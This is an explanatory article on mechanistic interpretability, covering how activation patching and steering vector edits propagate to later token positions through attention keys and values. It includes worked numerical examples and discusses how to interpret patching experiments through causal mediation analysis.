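# How activation patches and steering vectors spread to later token positions through attention

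## Background: token positions, attention and edits to hidden states

Activation patching and activation steering both change a language model's internal state while the model processes a text. Researchers use patching to find out which parts of a model carry a particular piece of information, and steering to push a model's behaviour in some direction, such as towards or away from flattery. In both cases, the researcher picks a layer and one or more positions in the text, changes the vector of numbers that the model holds there, and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. The change then spreads to later positions in a way that depends on how a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, passes information along a sequence.

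### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position, which is its number in the sequence. A decoder-only transformer, the type that chatbots use, predicts the next token at every position. It first looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each position. After the last layer, the model converts each position's vector into scores called logits, one for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

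The vector at a given position and depth is the hidden state, written h with the position as a subscript. Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it by writing its negative, so a vector that a researcher adds before layer 10 is, by default, still there at layer 20.

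Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write one layer's update of position i as

mᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = mᵢ + MLP(mᵢ)

The brackets show which positions each part can use. The MLP uses only the vector at position i. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model applies the same MLP weights at each position independently and mixes nothing across positions. Attention uses the vectors at every position from 1 to i. In a standard transformer, then, a change at one position can reach another only through attention.

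Some recent hybrid models, such as Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, also carry information between positions through linear attention, which replaces most of their ordinary (softmax) attention layers and compresses earlier tokens into a recurrent state of fixed size. Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for each softmax layer. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a small dictionary and a question about one entry. They then replaced the output of one block of linear-attention layers, at the final position only, with the output from a run that had asked about a different entry. The model answered the other run's question in 99% of cases. Transplanting the block's recurrent state also redirected the answer. In these models, information can therefore still pass between positions when a method controls only softmax attention.

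### Inside an attention head

Attention in each layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream. A head multiplies the hidden state at each position by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers:

query: qᵢ = W_Q hᵢ

key: kⱼ = W_K hⱼ

value: vⱼ = W_V hⱼ

The query comes from the position i that receives information, and the keys and values come from the positions j that supply it. How well the query at i matches the key at j sets how much attention i pays to j. The value is what j contributes once i attends to it. With d for the number of entries in a key, the head computes

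score: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

weight: Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (sum of exp(sᵢₗ) over all l ≤ i)

output: oᵢ = sum of Aᵢⱼ vⱼ over all j ≤ i

and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps oᵢ back to the width of the residual stream. (Real models also rescale the hidden state before each part uses it, a step that these formulas leave out.)

Suppose a head at position 3 computes scores of 2, 1 and 0 for positions 1, 2 and 3. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values at those positions are the single numbers 1, 3 and −2, the output is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.09 × (−2), or about 1.2. The weights always sum to one, so if one position receives more attention, the others receive less in total.

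The restriction to j ≤ i is the causal mask. The model applies it by adding minus infinity to the score of every future position before the softmax, which gives those positions a weight of exactly zero. A change at position 5 therefore cannot affect positions 1 to 4 in any layer, but it can affect every position from 6 onwards, starting in the layer where the change enters and continuing in each layer above. The source position is the position of the edit, and a reading position is any later position whose heads can read the changed state.

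### Prompt, generation and the KV cache

A model produces text in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one forward pass (a single run through all the layers), computing all positions in parallel. During generation, it picks the next token from the probabilities at the last position, appends it, runs a forward pass for the new token alone, and repeats.

The heads at a new token use the keys and values of all earlier tokens but not their queries, as the formula for oᵢ shows. The model therefore saves keys and values in a KV cache when it first computes them. For each past token, the cache holds a key and a value for every head in every layer, or fewer where several heads share one key and value to save memory.

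An edit can continue to affect new tokens after it is switched off, partly because of the cache. Suppose a researcher changes the hidden state of a prompt token as it enters layer 10. The model computes that token's keys and values for layers 10 and up from the changed state and stores them. Later prompt tokens attend to these entries during prefill, which can alter their own entries. If the researcher then switches the edit off, every new token still attends to the altered entries because the model does not recompute them. The edit does not change the edited token's entries for layers 1 to 9.

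An edit can also affect later positions through the generated text. If it changes which token the model picks, that token becomes part of the context for every token that follows. Zhu and Zhu note that this happens with both prompting and steering.

### Activation patching

An edit is any change to a hidden state during a forward pass. Patching replaces the state; steering adds to it.

Patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in", which calls for "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome". The experiment takes three forward passes:

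1. In the clean run the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves its internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position the researcher overwrites the hidden state with the one from the clean run.

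The prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that position 4 in one corresponds to position 4 in the other. Some researchers skip the second prompt and corrupt the clean one by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak effect two to five times as high as swapping the tokens did. They recommend swapping because it gives the model the kind of input it normally processes.

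The usual yardstick is the logit difference, LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). Subtracting cancels anything that raises or lowers both answers equally, and the result is the logarithm of the ratio between their two probabilities. Researchers commonly rescale it:

patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and +0.5 in the patched run. The effect is then 3.5 / 7, or 0.5, so the patch restored half of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Zhang and Nanda prefer this measure to the plain probability of "Paris", which can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

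A large effect shows that the patched state was enough, in that context, to move the answer. A null result is harder to read. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to such tools for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, which is a little too quick. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the case of a component that works only when two inputs are both right. Restoring either input alone does nothing, though both matter. Copying in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, would expose them, since breaking either one breaks the behaviour. They call the clean-into-corrupted direction denoising and the reverse noising, and warn that the results need not mirror each other. (Their "source" is the prompt that supplies the activations, which has nothing to do with the source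 position.)

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed vector v that a researcher adds to the hidden state at one or more positions, with a number α to set the strength:

h → h + αv

(Here v is the steering vector and vⱼ is a head's value.) *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method that needs only one pair of prompts. In one example, the method runs a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracts the second prompt's hidden states from the first's at one layer, scales the difference and adds it to the hidden states of a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" as a declaration of love. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

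One pair of prompts will differ in more than the intended respect, so most later work averages over many. In the difference-of-means recipe,

v = (mean h over examples that show the behaviour) − (mean h over examples that show its opposite)

with all the hidden states from the same layer. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, started from multiple-choice questions, mostly out of existing Anthropic datasets, and turned each question into two prompts that were identical except for the answer letter at the end. They took the hidden state at that letter, averaged the differences, and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer that matched corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with α = 1 and fell to 0.45 with α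 = −1. The recipe is not infallible: adding the vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, moved that score slightly the wrong way, from 0.63 to 0.60.

Researchers can measure v at one token position and add it at another. Panickssery and colleagues measured it at one letter and used it to steer whole answers. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the common procedure of computing a candidate vector for each layer and token position and then selecting one.

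Patching and steering both add a vector to a hidden state. Replacing a corrupted state with a clean one is the same as adding the difference between them, so a patch's vector depends on the prompts, while steering adds the same vector whatever the text. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) observes that steering the residual stream changes the queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at the edited position all at once, and the same is true of patching. Of these, an attention head at a later position receives only the keys and values. The query is used only to compute attention at the edited position.

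### Why positions are not separate test cases

If a researcher steers tokens 1 to 10 of a text and leaves tokens 11 to 20 alone, the later tokens can't serve as a control group, because they attend to the steered states. Statisticians call it interference between units when the treatment of one unit changes the outcome of another. A proper control is a second run of the same prompt without the edit, though even that comparison gets harder once the two runs begin to generate different words. Measurements at the end of the text also combine the edit's direct effect with its indirect effect through the positions in between.

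Hidden states at different positions depend on one another even without edits. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later neuron combines the two words. A patch at "Peace" in a layer after that head therefore also carries information about "Nobel". In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that in real models the hidden states of the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Part of this is geometric, since 500 vectors can together reconstruct much of almost any other vector, but the correlations also changed with position in a way that those of an artificial comparison signal did not.

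Ignoring the dependence between tokens can make results look more statistically significant than they are. Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tested whether three kinds of prompt left different geometric traces in the small model GPT-2, using 45 prompts and 60 generated tokens for each. Counting the 2,700 tokens as separate cases inflated significance by a factor of 4 to 16 compared with counting prompts. Two measures of direction were highly significant in most of the 20 repetitions when tokens were counted, but reached significance in at most one when prompts were counted. Korun made no edits to hidden states. An edit can only add to the problem, because it gives all the later tokens a common cause. Steering one token and scoring the next 60 therefore yields 60 correlated measurements but only one independent observation of the edit's effect.

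## How an edit at one position changes attention at later positions

### One head, one layer

An edit at source position s adds a vector r to the hidden state there. For steering, r is αv; for a patch, it is the difference between the two runs' hidden states at s. In the first attention layer after the edit, a head at a later position i has the same query as in a run without the edit, because the edit has not yet affected position i. The keys and values at every position other than s are also unchanged. The edit can therefore affect the head's output at i only through the key and the value at s.

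The key at s changes by W_K r, which changes the score that s receives from i by

Δ = qᵢ · W_K r / √d

and the value at s changes by

u = W_V r

The same u applies at all later positions, but Δ differs between them because it depends on the query. The edit may therefore make one later token attend more to s and its neighbour attend less. Most current models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys, but not values, by an angle that depends on position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting score, which depends on the distance between the two tokens, so Δ also depends on that distance.

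Let a be the attention weight of s before the edit. The softmax exponentiates scores, so the edit multiplies the unnormalised weight of s by e^Δ and leaves the others alone. Dividing by the new total gives the new weight, a formula that Zhu and Zhu also derive:

a′ = a·e^Δ / (1 − a + a·e^Δ)

The other positions now share 1 − a′ instead of 1 − a, but they keep their proportions among themselves. Their mean value, weighted by attention, therefore stays where it was. Call it μ. The head's output was a·vₛ + (1 − a)·μ and is now a′·(vₛ + u) + (1 − a′)·μ, so it has changed by

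a′·u + (a′ − a)·(vₛ − μ)

An edit changes what the source position contributes when a later position attends to it (the value route) and how much attention the source position receives (the key route). When Δ is zero, only the value route remains, and its effect is a·u. When u is zero, only the key route remains, and its effect is (a′ − a)·(vₛ − μ).

Suppose three positions have attention weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and values of 0, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 0.5. An edit at position 1 adds 2 to its value and ln 2 (about 0.69) to its score. The higher score doubles the position's unnormalised weight, so its new attention weight is 0.5 / 1.25, or 0.4. The weighted average of the other two values, μ, is 2/3.

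| Edit at position 1 | Weight of position 1 | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | |
| Value +2 only | 0.25 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Score +ln 2 only | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Both | 0.40 | 1.20 | +0.70 |
| Both, sign reversed | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.21 |
| Both, twice as strong | 0.57 | 2.57 | +2.07 |

The value route alone gives +0.5 and the key route alone gives −0.1, which add up to +0.4, but the whole edit gives +0.7. The missing 0.3 is (a′ − a)·u, which arises because the extra attention falls on a value that the edit has also raised. The size of the effect through values therefore depends on whether the key route is open. Opening the value route adds 0.5 if the key route is closed and 0.8 if it is open. Both measurements are correct, so a study has to report which one it made.

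The key route on its own has a negative effect here because the extra attention goes to a position whose original value, 0, is below the average of the others. If vₛ had equaled μ, extra attention would have changed nothing. The last two rows of the table show what happens when the edit is flipped or scaled, as researchers routinely do in steering. Doubling the edit nearly triples its effect. Flipping its sign gives −0.21 rather than −0.7, because the lower score makes the head attend less to the lowered value.

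For very small edits, the joint term is negligible because it is the product of two small numbers. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026), which studies language models as chaotic systems, therefore splits a head's response to a tiny disturbance into two parts, one from the changed weights and one from the changed values. Attention only averages the values, so the value part can't exceed what the value and output matrices allow. The weight part depends on how close the weights are to 0 or 1. In the formula above, the slope of a′ with respect to Δ is a′(1 − a′), which is at most 1/4 and falls to zero as a′ approaches 0 or 1. A small change to the keys therefore barely affects the weights of a head that puts nearly all its attention on one token. Jaca and colleagues measured how evenly the heads of a small model spread their attention, on a scale from 0 (all on one position) to 1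 (equal everywhere), and got values between 0.4 and 0.8, so a disturbance could still change these weights.

An edit can also act through the key or the value alone. If a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and a head's values have 128, the head's value matrix maps at least 3,968 independent directions to zero. An edit along one of these directions can change the key without changing the value. Zhu and Zhu use such directions to show that, with the query and the other hidden states fixed, editing one token's hidden state can reproduce a head's response to an added prompt token.

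Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) edited features, which are directions in the hidden state that represent a recognisable concept. At the first "Sally", they removed the features for the name of an aunt or uncle, but only from the keys that selected heads use to compute attention scores. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". Editing keys alone can therefore change a model's answer. For refusal steering vectors, however, the evidence favours the value route.

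### The layers above

The single-head formula is exact for only one layer. Suppose the edit enters at layer 10. In that layer, the attention output at position i changes as described, which changes the input and output of the MLP at i. The edit also changes the query, attention and MLP output at the source position s. By layer 11, the changes in the key and value at s therefore include more than W_K r and W_V r. The query at i has also changed, as have the states at all positions between s and i.

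Attention scores are bilinear, as Kamath and colleagues stress: they are linear in the state at the reading position and linear in the state at the position it reads. If the query has changed by δq and a key by δk, the new score (leaving out the division by √d) is

(q + δq)·(k + δk) = q·k + q·δk + δq·k + δq·δk

In the first layer after the edit, attention scores at a later position i change only through q·δk. In later layers, the query at i has also changed, which adds the term δq·k. This term affects the score for every position that i can attend to, including ones the edit never reached. An edit at token 5 can therefore make token 20 shift its attention from token 2 to token 3, even though the representations of tokens 2 and 3 are unchanged.

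*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2026) compares two prompts that differ in one span of text and splits the change in a position's attention output exactly into three sums. The first is over the span itself, the second is over other positions whose states already differ, and the third is over positions that are still identical in both runs but receive different attention weights. The same algebra covers an edit to hidden states, with the edited positions in place of the span.

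Their split does not correspond to the key and value routes. In the worked example, the head's read from position 1, the edited position, rises from 0 to 0.8, while its read from the untouched positions falls by 0.1 because they receive less attention. Counting only the read from the edited position would give 0.8, which is more than the total effect of 0.7.

Later heads may also counteract an edit. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on about 3 to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough for the same effect when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer starts to. If so, the change at the end of the text understates the edit's effect in the layer where it was made.

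### One-step and relayed routes

On a one-step route, the reading position attends to the source position itself. On a relayed route, one or more positions in between read the edit and pass it on. With an edit at position 1, two attention layers above it and a reading position 3, there are three routes in all:

- position 3 reads position 1 in the lower layer
- position 3 reads position 1 in the upper layer
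- position 2 reads position 1 in the lower layer, and position 3 reads position 2 in the upper layer

An edit can also be relayed to a later position through a position in between. This takes at least two attention layers, because all positions in a layer compute their keys and values before any of them attends.

Relayed routes soon outnumber one-step routes. With three layers and a reading position three tokens after the source, there are 3 one-step routes (one per layer) and 7 relayed ones. If each layer has 12 heads and any head can carry a hop, there are 36 one-step routes and 2,592 relayed ones. In general, counting one head per layer, L attention layers give (L + k − 1)! / (k! (L − 1)!) routes to a position k tokens later, of which only L are one-step. With ten layers and a distance of ten tokens, there are 92,378 routes. Kamath and colleagues encountered the same growth when they tried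 to credit individual heads for an influence across several layers, and avoided it by measuring influence from each layer to the next.

How much does each route carry? Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, bound the sensitivity of one position's final state to a small change in another position's initial state:

sensitivity ≤ C^L × (sum over all routes of the product of the attention weights along the route)

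Here C is the largest factor by which any layer can magnify a small change. The weights are summed over heads, and the weight for staying at a position includes the residual stream. Each hop multiplies by another weight, so any one long relay is weak. The derivation holds the attention weights fixed, so the sum includes the value route over every hop but leaves out the key route and changed queries.

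Even when each relay is weak, relayed routes can together carry more of an edit than one-step routes because there are so many of them. Suppose that, in the earlier example with ten layers and ten tokens, every position gives 5% of its attention to each earlier position from the source onwards. If each hop passes on what it reads unchanged, the ten one-step routes together deliver 0.5 times the original edit, and the relayed routes deliver about 1.7 times. Real heads transform what they read, and contributions with opposite signs cancel, so these numbers show only that small attention weights are no reason to ignore relays.

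Edits near the beginning of a text also spread more through relays, because more later positions can pass them on. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this effect for an idealised network without residual connections in which every position attends equally to itself and everything before it. With one layer, all positions have the same influence. With H layers, a token at a fraction x of the way through the text has an influence proportional to (ln 1/x)^(H−1). A token 1% of the way in has about 7 times the influence of one at the midpoint with two layers, and 44 times with three. Wu and colleagues prove that in attention-only networks, the first token's share of the influence tends to one as the number of layers grows. Trained models have residual connections and selective heads, so neither result predicts the size of the effect in a real model, but the direction of the effect is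 a reason not to compare early and late edits as if they had the same opportunity to spread.

Some models let a position attend only to the most recent w tokens, itself included. An edit can then reach more distant positions only through intermediate positions, over several layers. With a window of 4, it can travel at most three tokens per layer, so it needs at least four layers to reach a position ten tokens later. Jaca and colleagues disturbed a model's prompt embeddings very slightly and varied the window. With a window of one token, the disturbance did not spread. With very small windows, the disturbed and undisturbed runs produced different words almost at once. With intermediate windows, the runs never diverged in their words, which they attributed to the prompt leaving the window while both runs were still generating the same words. The generated tokens could still have passed the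 difference on, but evidently too little of it survived to change a word.

### What stops or weakens an edit

The causal mask prevents an edit from affecting earlier positions. An edit can reach later positions only through the attention layers above it, so an edit at a later layer has fewer routes. There are 1,001 routes to a position ten tokens later with five layers left, 11 with two and 1 with one. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports that steering works best in the middle layers, even though earlier edits have more routes. The layers that read a direction must also be able to use it, which the number of routes doesn't measure.

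An edit after the last attention layer can change only the logits at its own position. In the middle of a prompt, it has no effect on the response, because the model does not use those logits. At the last position, it can change the next token, and it can affect later positions only through that token. Even if the logits change, the sampled token may stay the same. In about 90% of Jaca and colleagues' paired runs, the two runs at first chose identical tokens despite a small disturbance, then diverged quickly once a single token differed.

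An edit has less effect on later positions when they give the edited position little attention. If the attention weights stay fixed, a head passes on a·u, where a is the weight on the edited position and u is the change in that position's value vector. A weight of 0.002 therefore passes on 0.2% of the change. Weights this small are normal because many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which acts as an attention sink by absorbing attention that isn't useful elsewhere. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of Llama 405B's attention goes to that token in a typical prompt. At that rate, the other 99 tokens in a 100-token prompt share about 20%, or 0.2% each on average.

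Barbero and colleagues tested whether the sink limits the spread of a change by replacing one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" with "best", and comparing the hidden states at all positions and layers. The replacement changed the hidden states much more when the special token at the start was missing. Removing that token also changes the rest of the model's processing, so dilution may not explain the whole difference, but the attention patterns were visibly smoother without the token, as the dilution explanation requires.

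An edit can change the attention weight on its own position, so the amount of dilution is not fixed. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the first token by default but switches sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. An edit that supplied the feature such a head responds to could raise the edited position's weight from 0.002 to 0.5 by adding 6.2 to its attention score. If the sink token receives 80% of a head's attention, an edit that lowers its score by 2 cuts its weight to 35% and more than triples the weight of every other position.

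Normalisation rescales the edit before any head reads it. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state by its root-mean-square size. If the state at s has length 100 and the edit adds a vector of length 50 at a right angle, the new length is about 112. After normalisation, the edit makes up 0.45 of the length, and the original content shrinks to 0.89 of what it was. An edit that points along the existing state doesn't change what the heads read, because normalisation removes any change in length alone. Jaca and colleagues note that the residual stream keeps this change. The single-head formula stays exact if Δ and u are the differences in score and value after normalisation, but Δ and u then no longer grow in proportion to α. With a very strong vector, the normalised state approaches the direction of v, and later positions can read hardly anything else from s.

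### Many positions edited at once

Steering usually adds the same vector at many positions. If the query at the reading position is unchanged, and normalisation and rotary embeddings are ignored, each edited position gets the same u and, as Zhu and Zhu point out, the same multiplier e^Δ. The edited positions therefore act like one position whose weight is the sum of theirs. In the worked example, editing position 1, 2 or 3 alone changes the output by +0.7, +1.5 or +0.7 respectively. Editing all three changes it by exactly +2.0, less than the +2.9 sum of the separate changes. When every visible position is edited, all their scores change by the same amount, so the attention weights stay the same and the output changes by the full u.

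If the steering also covers the reading position i, its query changes too. Cheng and colleagues expand the steered scores into the four terms given earlier. The two terms that contain the change in the keys are then the same for every position that position i can attend to, so they cancel in the softmax and only δq·k can shift attention. Normalisation makes the cancellation inexact because it scales the vector differently at each position, and rotary embeddings also make it inexact. The cancellation may still partly explain why Cheng and colleagues, who steered all positions, found that attention weights mattered little. Steering only the response, as Panickssery and colleagues did with Llama 2, changes the keys of response tokens but not those of the prompt, so response tokens can gain or lose attention relative to the prompt.

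From the next layer on, each steered position carries its own edit plus whatever it has read from earlier edits. With 100 steered positions, there are 4,950 pairs in which the later position can read the earlier one directly, and more routes that pass through intermediate positions. If only the edit at position 50 is switched off, that position still reads the 49 earlier edits and passes their effects on. The test therefore measures what the edit contributes when the other 99 are present, which can differ from its effect when it is the only edit. Zhu and Zhu's rule for replacing many weak edits with one strong one has to account for the same interactions.

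## What a patch at a single position measures

A standard patching experiment changes one hidden state, runs the rest of the model, and measures the effect on the output at the end of the text as a single number. That number combines the effects of every route from the edit to the output, including routes that take one step and routes relayed through other positions, through both keys and values. Researchers use terms from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, to specify which part of an effect a measurement captures.

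### Total, direct and indirect effects

In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin, called the mediator, also affects the disease. The drug's total effect is the difference in health between taking it and not taking it. Its direct effect is the difference it makes if patients take only as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. Its indirect effect is the difference the aspirin makes if patients go without the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have with it.

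A researcher can rerun a language model under any combination of conditions, whereas a patient can't both receive a drug and go without it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and measured the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she". The ratio rose from 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of about 93 times the starting value. They studied neurons and attention heads as mediators. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man".

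An activation patch measures both the indirect effect of changing the prompt, through the patched state, and the total effect of changing that state, because nothing after the patch is held fixed. Papers on patching often report "indirect effects" in the first sense, but the same numbers are total effects when the question is what an edit to the state does.

### What "direct" can mean between two positions

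*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) defines the direct effect of changing a state as the change in output when every other variable keeps its original value. A change at the output's own position can have a direct effect because the residual stream carries it to the logits even if all later attention and MLP outputs are frozen.

In a standard transformer, an edit at an earlier position always has zero direct effect in this sense because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, only attention can carry the effect to a later position. If a researcher freezes the attention outputs at position 8, an edit at position 5 doesn't change the logits at position 8, however large its total effect.

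A "direct" effect of an earlier token must therefore mean something weaker. It can mean either the effect along one-step routes, in which position 8 reads position 5 itself while positions 6 and 7 stay frozen, or the effect along routes that avoid some named components, such as the MLPs at position 5. These can differ widely. If an MLP at position 5 has to turn "Space Needle" into "Seattle" before position 8 reads it, the one-step effect is large and the effect that avoids the MLPs is near zero. A reported direct effect is hard to interpret without a list of what the researcher froze. Path patching and attention knockout are two ways to do this freezing.

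### Restoring, corrupting and the missing remainder

Restoring a state (denoising) and corrupting one (noising) measure different quantities. Write Y(x, m) for the output when the rest of the model runs on prompt x and the patched state comes from prompt m. The possible comparisons are:

total = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

restoring = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

corrupting = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

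bypass = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

The bypass, or direct effect, is the part of the prompt change's effect that does not pass through the patched state. For a residual-stream patch at one position, it passes through all the other positions and includes any information that attention moved to them from the source position in layers below the patch.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that

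total = restoring + bypass + interaction

corrupting = restoring + interaction

The interaction measures how much the effect of the patched state depends on what the rest of the model is doing. The corrupting effect and the bypass always sum to the total, but the restoring effect and the bypass do so only if the interaction is zero. (Terminology adds to the confusion: Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the restoring quantity, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a convention that gives the name to the corrupting one.)

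Suppose the output is 1 when the model shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not:

| The behaviour | Restoring | Corrupting | Bypass | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs both the state and the rest | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| needs either one | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| gets half from each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe restoring a state as a test of whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and corrupting it as a test of whether it is necessary. A state can pass either test and fail the other. In the worked example of a single head, the 0.3 left over when an edit acts through both keys and values is the same kind of interaction.

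In real models, the remainder can be larger than the effect. In indirect object identification, a much-studied task, a model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired such prompts with versions that used three unrelated names. Restoring one attention head in GPT-2 small raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting the same head lowered it by only 0.294. The head ranked first of 144 by one measure and twelfth by the other. In GPT-2 medium, the rank correlation between the two measures across all heads was 0.15.

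The gap nearly disappears when the prompts are similar. With prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. The interaction can't exceed the product of how far the corruption moves the patched state, how far it moves the rest, and how sharply the output curves in between. This explains a result that surprised Vig and colleagues. Using prompts that differed in a single pronoun, they found that direct and indirect effects through attention heads nearly summed to the total effect.

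The neuron effects were far from additive. In GPT-2 small, the effects of patching neurons one at a time summed to 4.0, while patching all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. Part of this gap comes from measuring effects as a ratio of probabilities, where contributions that add in logits multiply.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used restoration to look for where a model recalls facts, a method they called causal tracing. The 48-layer GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of normal embeddings. They then restored the clean hidden state at each position and layer, one at a time.

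Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half. Recovery was high at this "early site" and at a "late site", the last token of the prompt in the last layers. Restoring only MLP outputs at the early site brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the late site.

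They also measured how much of a patch's effect remains when chosen components can't respond to it. After restoring a state at the subject token, they froze the later MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Evidently, the middle MLPs had to process the early states before useful information could reach the end of the prompt. Freezing the attention outputs at that token instead did not produce this pattern. This blocked only the information that attention brought into the subject token. Blocking all the information that attention carried from the subject token to later tokens would have reduced the effect to zero at every layer.

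Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLPs at the subject's last token recall the fact and that attention in higher layers copies it to the end. On this account, the two sites hold the same information at different depths. Suppose the output depends only on a signal that one head in layer 25 copies from the subject token to the last token. Restoring the subject token then scores 1 at every layer up to 25 and 0 above, while restoring the last token scores 0 up to layer 25 and 1 above. Adding a score of 1 from each site would give twice the total effect.

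The high score at the late site is also partly guaranteed. The model computes its answer from the last token's final state, so restoring that state recovers the full 18.6 points whatever the mechanism. A late state contains the results of earlier computation, so patching it alone can restore the behaviour even though the behaviour depends on many earlier components, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example.

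### The "John and Mary" map

The move is easier to see with two prompts that differ in one word. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, used the "John and Mary" sentence as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave the bag to" in the second clause, so the right answer becomes "John". Patching the residual stream of GPT-2 small at each position and layer gives this pattern:

| Patched position | Below layer 7 | Layers 7 and 8 | Above layer 8 |
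|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before the second clause | zero | zero | zero |
| The name in the second clause | high | falling | low |
| "gave the bag" | near zero | near zero | near zero |
| The final "to" | low | rising | high |

Much of this map follows from the set-up. The tokens before the second clause are the same in both prompts, and the causal mask keeps the later difference from reaching them, so a patch there replaces a state with an identical one. Before the first layer, patching the second name is the same as swapping the word, so it must restore everything. After the last layer, only the final position affects the prediction. The experiment was needed to show that the signal moves abruptly from the second name to the final position, at layers 7 and 8, without stopping at any token in between.

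A relay through a single intermediate token would produce a high score at that token's position in some layer, but a relay spread over several tokens could go unnoticed, because restoring any one of them would have little effect.

The map also doesn't show what the model does with the name. The model could detect at the second name that it is a repeat and move that information to the end, or it could move the name itself and make the comparison there. Both would produce the same map. Other experiments on this task favour the first explanation, because they found heads that detect the repetition at the second name and other heads, in layers 7 and 8, that move the result to the end.

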